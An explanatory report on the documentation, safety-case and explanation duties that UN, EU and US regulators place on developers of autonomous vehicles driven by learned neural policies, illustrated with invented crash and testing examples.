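# What regulators require autonomous vehicle developers to explain about learned driving policies

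## Learned driving policies and three kinds of explanation

An automated vehicle can drive itself, at least in some places and conditions. Regulators require developers of these vehicles to document how the driving system works, record what it does on the road and account for its failures. Developers can do this fairly easily when engineers have written the vehicle's behaviour as explicit rules, because they can identify the rule that led to a mistake. As of 2026, however, the leading systems drive using neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training process sets, so no engineer has written down why the vehicle brakes when it does.

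How much of an obstacle this is depends partly on the engineering and partly on what a given rule means by "explain".

### How a network learns to drive

A learned driving policy is a trained model that maps sensor input to a planned path, or directly to steering, braking and acceleration. The input at a given instant, called the observation, usually includes camera images and the vehicle's speed, and often radar and lidar (laser distance measurement). A planned path is a sequence of positions for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows.

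Most policies start with imitation learning. People drive, the vehicle records what its sensors received and what the driver did, and a computer adjusts the network until its output resembles the driver's. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the objective this way:

$$\underset{\theta}{\text{minimise}} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(o_i;\theta),\, a_i\big)$$

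The index *i* numbers the recorded moments from 1 to *N*. At moment *i*, *o<sub>i</sub>* is the observation and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the human driver's action, either the path driven or the steering and acceleration applied. *F* is the network and θ (theta) is all its adjustable numbers, so *F*(*o<sub>i</sub>*; θ) is the network's output for the same observation. The loss ℓ measures the difference between that output and the driver's action, often as a squared distance. If the driver passed a parked van at 1.2 metres and the network's path passes it at 0.9, that point on the path adds 0.3 squared, or 0.09, to the total. Training repeatedly adjusts θ to reduce this total.

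The formula includes no term for pedestrians or right of way, so the network learns to detect or respond to them only because doing so lowers the total. In an early demonstration at the chipmaker NVIDIA, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 250,000 adjustable numbers on some 72 hours of driving, with the human steering angle as the only training signal. The network learned to detect the outline of the road although nobody had labelled roads for it. The researchers also found that they could not cleanly separate the parts that detect features from the parts that steer. Current networks are vastly larger, which has made this separation even harder.

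The data also omit the driver's reasons. Codevilla and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the observation fully accounts for the action. This fails at a junction, where the same image can precede a left or a right turn, depending on a destination that only the driver knows. They addressed this by giving the network a command such as "turn right at the next intersection", but the command conveys little beyond the destination. If a driver slows because she knows that a nearby school lets out at three, the data record her slowing but not her reason for it.

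A policy trained by imitation can also compound its own errors. If it strays slightly from the human path, it enters situations that are rare in its training data, where it errs more and strays further. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that a recorded path is only one driver's choice on one occasion, so the loss can penalise an alternative that was just as safe. Developers therefore often add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in simulation and receives a numerical reward or penalty after each action. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe it as common practice to use the first stage to produce something like a competent human driver and the second to work on rare and dangerous cases. *AXE* (2026), a technical report, describes a model trained this way for a simulated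 driving challenge. The model first learns from real driving logs to choose among 8,192 candidate paths. It then drives in a simulator that penalises sideways deviations of between 1 and 4 metres and ends the attempt immediately after a collision or a departure from the road.

After the second stage, saying that human drivers did the same is no longer enough to explain a manoeuvre, because the reward may have produced it. But the reward is written down, which makes it one of the few influences on the policy that a regulator can read directly.

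Official documents differ on whether the policy keeps changing after sale. The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, warned in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that AI-based code may rewrite itself in use and so invalidate its certification. A United Nations working document, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes a different practice, in which regulated safety systems do not learn in the field and every retrained version is assessed again. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, describes its own updates in much the same way. If this practice is general, investigators can in principle rerun the fixed version of the policy that was in use at the time of any crash.

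### Modular and end-to-end designs

In the older, modular design, separate programs handle separate parts of driving. One locates the vehicle on a map. A perception module detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. A planning module then computes a path, which a control module turns into steering, throttle and brake commands. The modules may contain neural networks, but people can read the outputs passed between them, such as a box labelled "pedestrian", a forecast track or a path. When the car brakes late, an engineer can check these outputs in sequence to find the first wrong one.

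Modular systems are easier to understand, but engineers cannot write a rule for every odd situation on a public road, and each hand-off between modules can discard information that a later module needs. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but "codifying human values was really difficult".

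An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained model that handles everything from perception to decision. Training adjusts the entire network to reduce the error in its final output, so the signals inside take whatever form serves that goal, whether or not people can interpret them. Guan and colleagues note that failures can be harder to debug and that the model may learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own motion while underusing the camera images. They prefer a planned path to raw steering commands as the output, because engineers can check whether the path would cause a collision or cross a road boundary before the car follows it.

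Companies use the term "end-to-end" loosely. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that it describes a way of training, and that a system with several modules can be end-to-end. By that standard, nearly every leading developer qualifies. A regulator would learn more by asking which parts of its system each developer has kept readable or added as a check.

Tesla's system is the closest to a purely end-to-end design. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of handwritten rules with a single network running from cameras to controls. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as developers taking the same approach. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describing the company's Alpamayo model as trained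 "from camera-in to actuation-out". But the software NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a classical safety system in parallel with the end-to-end one. Wayve's published diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

Waymo has settled on a hybrid design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that outputs both readable items, such as objects and road layout elements, and learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents that layer as the answer to "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems. Axios observed that the standards Waymo recommends also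 favour Waymo, which has a long head start, and this is a reason to give less weight to the company's judgment of its rivals.

Its design also leaves questions open. The checking layer is itself AI-based, so investigators may find it as hard to explain why it let a bad path through as why the model generated that path. The part of the model that generates paths uses embeddings as well as objects, so a log that lists a pedestrian shows that the system detected her, but not that the detection shaped the path.

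### Automated driving in law

Legal categories depend more on who is responsible for the driving than on how the network is designed. The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes everything a driver does in real time, from watching the road to steering and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The definition applies only within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, day and night, in any weather except snow.

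In the other category, driver assistance, a person must supervise throughout and remains the driver, however much the software does. The engineering body SAE International grades automation in levels and reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request; from Level 4, the system needs no human driver inside its ODD. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive a whole urban trip but is still driver assistance. The company's robotaxi pilot in Austin relies on the same end-to-end architecture, so developers can have quite different legal duties for two very similar networks.

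Jurisdictions also differ in when they examine a vehicle. The European Union uses type approval, in which a public authority must approve each vehicle type as meeting the rules before it can be sold. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply with federal standards and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), for example, acknowledges Waymo's June 2026 notice of a recall covering up to 3,871 units of its fifth-generation ADS. The two kinds of authority tend to want different explanations, because one that acts before sale has test results and arguments to go on, while one that acts afterwards usually starts from something that went wrong.

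### Three things "explain" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 25 metres ahead. The car begins to brake 1.2 seconds after she comes into view, decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, and hits her at about 31 km/h. At the same deceleration, it would have stopped just short of her if it had begun braking within 0.8 seconds.

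That paragraph is one kind of explanation, a reconstruction, which uses records and physical evidence to describe what happened in order. To produce it, an investigator needs video, data from on-board recorders, and confirmation that the ADS was driving. The record may also include the system's internal outputs. If the log shows that the planned path ran straight ahead until 1.2 seconds had passed, the investigator knows more exactly what the car did but still does not know why.

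A causal explanation identifies which inputs or internal states made the policy act as it did. Several would fit this crash. Perhaps the pedestrian's dark coat blended into the van, and the network did not represent her as a person until she reached the light of a street lamp. Perhaps the network detected her at once but predicted that she would wait for the car to pass. Or it may have learned a shortcut, keeping its speed because human drivers in the training data rarely braked on streets like that one. The reconstruction would be the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair, so a developer who guesses wrong may retrain the policy and leave the fault in place. To keep known risks from resurfacing, the ITF recommends designing AI systems to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions.

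A causal explanation can also be fluent but false. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision its faithfulness. Techniques for finding the cause include rerunning the policy with one thing changed, tracing its output back to inputs and internal states, and having the model write out its reasons. These techniques differ considerably in how far anyone can check their faithfulness.

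The remaining kind of explanation, a safety justification, is an argument that the system behaves safely enough, whether or not anyone understands how it works. For the invented car, the evidence would include how often the policy brakes late at dusk, how many kilometres of simulated and real driving that rate is based on, and how human drivers perform in the same conditions. The European regulation requires manufacturers to document that an ADS is free of unreasonable risk, which it defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. UN Regulation No. 185 requires a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, for the same purpose.

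A justification of this sort can still hold after the crash, because freedom from unreasonable risk does not mean freedom from accidents. But the cause of the crash, once discovered, may invalidate it. For example, a human driver who overlooks people in dark coats endangers one street at a time, but if a learned policy does so, every car in a fleet of several thousand has the same blind spot.

### Who asks, and what for

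An approval authority decides whether a vehicle type may go on sale. At that stage it has no crash to reconstruct, and it relies mainly on the justification. Causal knowledge helps indirectly, because evidence that a policy brakes for the right reasons gives some grounds for trusting it in untested situations.

A defect investigator starts from an incident and has to find out whether it belongs to a pattern, and whether the proposed repair will end that pattern. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows how much information this can require. The agency sent it to Waymo after one of the company's cars drove past a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA demanded video of each such incident, synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, which is material for a reconstruction. It also asked for a brief explanation of the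 "decision-making" behind each collision or potential traffic violation, together with the causal factors and failure mechanisms. Finally, it requested the measures Waymo uses to judge its system's safety, which are material for a justification.

NHTSA told Waymo to add views of "perception, planning, or other elements" that had influenced the decision where the video did not make the behaviour fully interpretable. Modular and hybrid systems have such elements to display, but a network that turns camera images straight into steering commands has no planned path to draw, so its developer would need another technique to identify what influenced the output.

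Crash investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, examine single events in depth to recommend changes, and leave liability to others. They first need a reconstruction of the crash, then enough about its cause to know whether to address the vehicle, the road or the operator. A court decides who pays or who is guilty, and may need less explanation to do so. If the law asks only whether the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect, the gap between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds could prove much of the injured pedestrian's case, regardless of what happened inside the network. If she must prove a particular defect, she needs a causal explanation, but the company she is suing has the policy, the logs and the engineers needed to produce one.

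## The safety case required by the United Nations regulation

An authority that approves vehicles before sale relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety justification, so the required contents of that justification are important. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both require the manufacturer to write a safety case for its ADS. Three months before the vote, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the company's safety processes, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

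### Two treaties, one set of requirements

The rules come in two texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), because countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, compares them. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and others that use type approval work under the 1958 Agreement, where a UN Regulation binds the parties that apply it and they recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement covers a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada. A GTR is a template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into domestic law. The technical requirements in the two texts have a shared foundation.

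The vote therefore required the United States to consider the GTR but not to adopt it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should begin its own process for adopting all or part of a new GTR, and that a party that concludes it cannot do so must tell WP.29 why in writing. China is already drafting a national regulation based on the GTR. Its delegate told GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles that prepared both texts, that the Chinese version adds more detailed provisions.

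Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. The treaty procedure takes longer than the roughly one month that UN News (2026) reported in June. A country can accept the Regulation but delay applying it. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, told the news agency AFP that he expected entry into force in January and that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks".

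The Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies to features whether or not they need a person ready to take over. It does not cover driver assistance, so a supervised system such as Tesla's would need no safety case.

GRVA has also prepared a guidance and interpretation document, which gives explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). It went to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026. It could be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), so the first applicants may have to start work before they know its final wording.

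### Describing the system and auditing the company

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade association, commented to NHTSA clause by clause on the January 2026 draft of the GTR and quoted many of its duties. WP.29 adopted a later version. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the last amendments to the parallel Regulation mostly changed numbering and punctuation, but some concerned data recording and fallback (what happens when the system cannot continue driving).

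A manufacturer begins by describing the system, its safety concept and its ODD, which limits what the rest of the safety case must cover. A robotaxi company that excludes snow needs no evidence that its vehicles drive well in snow, but it must show that they respond safely when snow begins to fall, if necessary by coming to a controlled stop (a "mitigated risk condition" in the texts). Engineers can write the ODD's boundary into a modular system as a rule, but an end-to-end network contains no such rule. It will produce a path for a snow-covered street whether or not its training data included one, so the developer needs another way to detect that the vehicle has left its ODD.

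The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system (SMS), its processes for controlling safety over the life of the ADS. The draft covers how the company identifies and manages risks and passes safety requirements on to suppliers. With a learned policy, an auditor might ask who chooses the training data, who decides that a retrained version is good enough to release, and what happens when a new version drives better in rain but worse at roundabouts, all of which are decisions that people make and the company can document.

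The Alliance objected that good processes depend on the people who carry them out and do not guarantee any particular level of safety. It also found that the draft did not clearly specify auditors' qualifications, set a frequency for audits, or settle whether an audit in one jurisdiction would count in another. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, saw more value in the SMS in its comments on the same draft, because software changes after approval and a company needs a procedure for keeping its safety claims true.

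An audit is harder when the carmaker buys its driving system from another company. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and its vehicle certification agency discussed letting suppliers obtain approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments of the same system, but they also warned that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For a learned policy, the supplier may be the only company with the training data.

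### The competent and careful human driver

The claims in a safety case must cover the duties set out in the regulation. Under the January draft, the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions", and the ADS "shall comply with traffic rules". The manufacturer has to show this for ordinary traffic, critical situations and system failures. The ADS must also meet a general requirement to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, an outline by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes this as a central principle of the Regulation, together with the absence of unreasonable risk.

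The draft compares the driving system with a good driver rather than the average driver, whose crash record includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But it does not say how good that driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal that would have the manufacturer explain how it determined and applied the benchmark. The proposal mentions approaches based on a reference driver or on behaviour. Another proposed amendment to the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls the careful driver a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". It allows manufacturers to combine approaches and does not presume that any one of them is better.

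A reference driver is a model of a careful person with a fixed reaction time and braking strength. The choice of reference driver can decide whether an ADS passes. In the hypothetical crash from section 1, the car was travelling at 50 km/h, began to brake after 1.2 seconds and hit the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. If the model driver brakes just as hard but starts after 1.0 second, the impact speed is about 22 km/h, and the ADS has done worse than the benchmark. If the model driver starts after 1.5 seconds, the impact speed is about 42 km/h, and the same ADS easily passes.

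A behaviour-based approach would start with what careful drivers do, such as slowing down beside parked vans that could hide someone. At 40 km/h, the car could have taken the full 1.2 seconds to react and still stopped nearly 3 metres short of the pedestrian. This approach would identify the car's speed as the problem, which a manufacturer would miss if it started its reference driver at 50 km/h.

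The Alliance and Consumer Reports, which disagree about much else, both consider the benchmark too vague. The Alliance points out that the draft sets no baseline and no method for showing equivalence, and it cites NHTSA's 2025 statement that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". For now, the Alliance would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. That test has no numerical threshold either, so the authority would still be judging the manufacturer's reasoning. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria that NHTSA can use to check a company's claim.

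The Alliance also calls the ban on causing collisions unachievable, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. The ban covers only collisions that the car causes, which presumably excludes being hit from behind by another driver at a red light. But someone has to decide what caused each crash, and the Alliance notes that the draft acknowledges how complex this can be.

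### Supporting a claim about pedestrians

The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Simulation can test far more situations than the other two, but its results are useful only if it resembles reality, so the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. The draft requirements for this also cover the qualifications of individual staff who work with the simulation tools, which the Alliance considers excessive.

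The credibility of a simulation is harder to establish for an end-to-end system. Engineers can test a modular planner by giving it a list of objects and their positions. A network that drives from camera images needs simulated images, and it may react to flaws in them that a person would not notice.

Suppose a robotaxi company has an end-to-end policy and claims that, within its ODD, the vehicle fails to yield to a crossing pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. The company could divide the claim as follows (all figures are invented).

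| Part of the claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the pedestrians that the vehicle will meet | The scenarios combine known pedestrian behaviours with the lighting, weather and road layouts of the ODD | A catalogue of scenarios, and a comparison with encounters logged on the same streets |
| The policy yields in these scenarios | It stops in time for pedestrians of different sizes, speeds and clothing | 200,000 simulated crossings and 400 track runs with a moving dummy |
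| The simulated results apply to real driving | The policy brakes at nearly the same moment in matching real and simulated scenes | Simulated copies of the 400 track runs, with the difference in braking time for each |
| The vehicle yields on public roads | Failures would have appeared in a large enough sample | 3,000 encounters with a safety driver on board and no failures |
| The claim stays true after updates | Every new version must pass the same tests before release | Release records from the SMS |

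The 3,000 encounters are just enough to support the figure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, and the encounters were independent of one another, the probability of seeing no failures would be

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

A rate that high would therefore produce such a clean record only about one time in twenty.

But the policy could still have the blind spot for dark coats that section 1 described. Suppose that 2% of the encounters, or 60 of them, involve a person in a dark coat at dusk, and that the policy fails to yield in 1 in 50 of these. The probability of 60 such encounters without a failure is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%, so the company could easily miss the problem. The claim would still be true, because the overall failure rate would be only 1 in 2,500. To rule out this kind of fault, an assessor has to ask for results broken down by clothing and lighting,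 as well as the total.

An end-to-end system may have no readable output that shows how often it detects people in dark coats. The company then has to infer the weakness from the vehicle's behaviour, so someone must first think of testing dark coats. Regulation No. 185 helps a little, since one of its annexes lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but the list may not cover clothing. The draft GTR also requires the safety case to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the Alliance complains that it gives no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient. This gap is serious for a learned policy, because the network may be sensitive to features of a scene that no engineer would have considered relevant.

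### Who checks the safety case

Consumer Reports wrote to NHTSA in February 2026 that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It warned that if nobody outside the company evaluates the argument, the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough for public roads, and the safety case becomes a documentation exercise. It asked for an independent assessment by either NHTSA or outside experts.

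Regulation No. 185 addresses much of this objection. Before the vehicle goes on sale, a type approval authority must assess the safety case, the SMS and the credibility of the test environments. The draft GTR also allows the authorities to run their own confirmatory tests and requires an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance notes that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and argues that a separate internal team should be enough.

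The GTR's answer is weaker because each country chooses how to apply it. The Alliance believes that review before deployment is essentially type approval, and that NHTSA lacks the legal authority and technical infrastructure for it. The Alliance supports safety cases in principle but wants the agency to check them through document reviews and audits, and to focus on problems that appear after deployment. It also fears that detailed safety cases would expose trade secrets and give plaintiffs' lawyers material to use in court. NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, with comments open until July 2027. Unless the agency adds some form of review, a safety case written under voluntary guidance would be close to what Consumer Reports fears.

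The Alliance also claims that no jurisdiction, in the United States or elsewhere, has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth the GTR envisages. The association has an interest in lighter review and offers little evidence for such a broad claim. But if it is even partly right, a European authority could also grant an approval based on arguments it cannot test. Mutual recognition would extend the problem to other countries, since a manufacturer needs to convince only one authority. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that receive an approval from elsewhere. The British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

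The Regulation itself also has gaps. In September 2026 Britain circulated a paper comparing the Regulation's requirements with its assessment provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper identifies requirements with no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. An authority can presumably still examine a requirement that has no specific assessment provision, but two authorities may examine it quite differently.

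### Monitoring after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how its vehicles perform and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities, a process called in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR). The rules distinguish critical occurrences from a broader class of significant ones. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft: timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends.

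The thresholds in the draft include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance considers these too broad, because someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and a harmless bump can leave an automated vehicle undrivable by slightly damaging a sensor. The Alliance prefers the thresholds that NHTSA already uses for crash reports. But authorities have a reason to want the minor cases. A fault that causes a tow-away could cause an injury in slightly different circumstances, and with a learned policy these small events may be the first sign of a weakness that the tests missed.

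Consumer Reports would add the distance driven with the ADS engaged, because ten crashes in 1 million kilometres call for a different response than ten in 10 million. It also wants each report to state whether the vehicle had left its ODD and whether a remote operator was involved.

Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a small fleet is dangerous, so the European Commission has been studying measurements that might reveal danger earlier. It presented a test of these safety performance indicators to the UN drafting group in October 2026. The data came from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded ordinary people driving, and contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One indicator was distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front. Another was time-to-collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it closes, so a gap of 20 metres closing at 5 metres per second gives 4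 seconds.

The Commission measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time-to-collision 0.832.

These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false. With an AUC of about 0.88, a threshold might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one recording in 10,000 contains a crash, only about one flagged recording in 2,500 would contain one. The indicators are more useful for comparing fleets or software versions. If the share of flagged driving doubles after an update, the manufacturer has a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt.

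The drivers in SHRP2 were human, and an ADS may fail in different ways. For example, it could keep a safe distance from the car in front but fail to detect people in dark coats. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to field data.

It has also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan suits learned policies because a fault in a policy is present in every vehicle that runs it.

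### Artificial intelligence and causal explanation

The rules apply to learned policies as they do to any other driving software. The draft GTR, as quoted by the Alliance, is "performance based and technology neutral". The draft contained a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and in December 2025 the international associations of carmakers and suppliers submitted a paper to clarify it, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). The subjects GlobalAutoRegs lists for the November 2026 version of the guidance document range from driving performance and the SMS to test environments and monitoring, but do not include AI. A separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles, due in June 2027.

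The safety case must explain engineers' design choices and justify the resulting behaviour. A manufacturer could do both without knowing why its network braked late on a particular occasion. None of the duties that the Alliance, Consumer Reports or GlobalAutoRegs describes would require it to show which inputs or internal states produced an individual decision.

The reports after deployment come closest to requiring a causal explanation. According to the Alliance, they call for analyses of occurrences and "root cause determinations". How much a manufacturer must explain about an end-to-end system depends on how detailed an analysis the authority accepts. For the hypothetical crash, a manufacturer might only reconstruct the event and report that the vehicle began to brake too late. It might add that the policy regularly brakes late for people in dark coats at dusk in repeated simulations.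 This pattern may be enough to design a repair and test whether it works. To determine whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and expected her to wait, the manufacturer would have to look inside the network or devise experiments that separate the two possibilities.

Governments have begun to discuss whether the rules should go further. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems, partly because root cause analysis is difficult, while the Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would regulate the company's processes instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the mandate for a second phase, the drafting group is expected to produce at least two rounds of amendments, with draft proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

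## European Union rules on documentation, AI and evidence in court

While the UN drafting group considers requirements for end-to-end systems, a company that wants to run driverless vehicles in the European Union already needs approval under EU rules. Among other things, it must tell the authority how it arrived at its system's driving logic. Two other EU laws affect what developers have to explain. The AI Act requires logging, transparency and explanation, but hardly any of these duties apply directly to vehicles. The new product liability directive helps an injured person obtain the company's evidence and sometimes win a case without a full explanation of the crash.

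### Vehicles and numbers

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive without supervision within a predefined area, as robotaxis do, on a fixed route between two hubs, or when parking themselves. Separate UN regulations govern automated lane-keeping systems and supervised driver assistance.

The EU allows robotaxis and hub-to-hub vehicles only in small series. A company may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the Union, and in return the vehicles are exempt from certain other approval rules. A company with one vehicle type would need until the third year to register as many vehicles as Waymo recalled in June 2026.

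In 2022 the European Commission planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. So far it has lifted the cap only for automated parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* set the technical requirements in March 2026, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188*, published that June, added automated parking to the list for unlimited approval. ERTICO, a public-private partnership for intelligent transport, called the March step a "green light" moment, but it did not change the cap on robotaxis.

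The parking rules require the manufacturer to specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, which is an unusually testable claim about perception. Testers then place an object of that size in the vehicle's path, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the vehicle has to stop. This test works on any system, whether or not anyone can interpret the signals inside its network.

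The March amendment also adjusted several definitions to follow the "evolving" UN framework. Its recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law) do not mention UN Regulation No. 185, which WP.29 adopted three months later, and they do not settle whether that Regulation will replace the 2022 EU rules or apply alongside them. The two have much in common, including audits of the safety management system and in-service reporting. But the EU rules cover only fully automated vehicles, and manufacturers derive their own acceptance criteria from several inputs, one of which is data on competent and careful drivers.

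### The information document

An application for approval starts with an information document, a form whose brief entries become part of the approval. Items 17.1 to 17.7 describe the ADS and the case for its safety, and another item lists the data the vehicle records.

| Item | What the manufacturer supplies | What changes with an end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1 General description | The ODD and basic performance, such as detecting and responding to objects | Little, because the company can describe both from outside |
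| 17.2 Functions | The main functions, inside the vehicle and outside it (remote servers, for example) | One network may perform several of the functions listed |
| 17.3 Components | Control units, sensors, actuators, maps and other hardware | Almost nothing |
| 17.4 Layout | A block diagram and a list of interconnections | The connections that shape a decision lie inside a single block |
| 17.5 Specifications | Normal and emergency operation, acceptance criteria, demonstration of compliance | Engineers specify the behaviour, then test whether training has produced it |
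| 17.6 Safety concept | The software architecture, the origin of the driving logic, and the handling of failures | The entries on architecture and logic become hard to complete |
| 17.7 Verification and validation | Scenarios, test methods, results, their uncertainty and their interpretation | This item has to carry most of the argument |

Under 17.6, the manufacturer first states that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. It then outlines the software architecture (17.6.2), perhaps as a block diagram. For a modular system, the diagram shows fairly well how the vehicle reaches a decision. But an accurate diagram of a purely end-to-end system might contain one large box between the cameras and the controls.

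The detailed rules in Annex III could lead a manufacturer to draw a more informative diagram. They require a schematic that covers perception and a "characterisation of decision-making", and they allow for diagrams that show functions combined in one computer as separate blocks "for clarity and ease of explanation". A company could therefore draw separate perception and planning boxes for a network that has no such division, although the NVIDIA researchers in section 1 could not cleanly separate the two even in a very small network. The diagram would be easy to read but would misrepresent how the system works. An assessor can guard against this by asking, for each arrow, whether engineers can log the signal it represents and what that signal means.

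### An honest answer to item 17.6.3

The next entry is titled "Means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". Annex III adds that the manufacturer must identify its design methods and tools, and show evidence of how it determined the realisation of the logic during development. Older UN rules on electronically controlled steering and braking contain almost the same sentence. Engineers wrote the logic for those systems, so the evidence could consist of specifications, code reviews and tests.

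For a learned policy, the item is more sensibly read as requiring the company to document the training, because training determined the logic. A company could read the item narrowly and describe only its handwritten software, but that would leave out the learned policy that drives the vehicle.

Suppose a robotaxi company takes this approach (the details are invented). It writes that no engineer specified when the vehicle should yield to a pedestrian. The network first learned to imitate 30,000 hours of driving by the company's staff in two cities, 5% of it at dusk. It then trained in simulation, where the reward penalised collisions, hard braking and slow progress, and the company lists the weights. The engineers trained nine versions and chose the one that braked late least often in 200,000 simulated crossings. A separate handwritten program rejects any path that crosses a kerb or a red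 light. The company adds that it cannot state the rule the network follows when yielding, and that it relies on the tests under item 17.7 to show that the vehicle yields.

The developer admits in this answer to not knowing the central point, but an assessor could still make good use of it. The assessor could ask how many pedestrians in dark coats appear in the 1,500 hours at dusk (five per cent of the 30,000). The penalty for slow progress may have taught the vehicle to keep its speed beside parked vans. The developer chose among nine versions based on simulated crossings, so it matters whether the simulator renders dark clothing realistically.

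But the answer describes where the policy came from, not what it computes. If the company repeated the training with the same data and reward but different random starting values for θ, it would get a different network. One network might have the blind spot for dark coats and the other might not, yet the same entry under 17.6.3 would be true of both.

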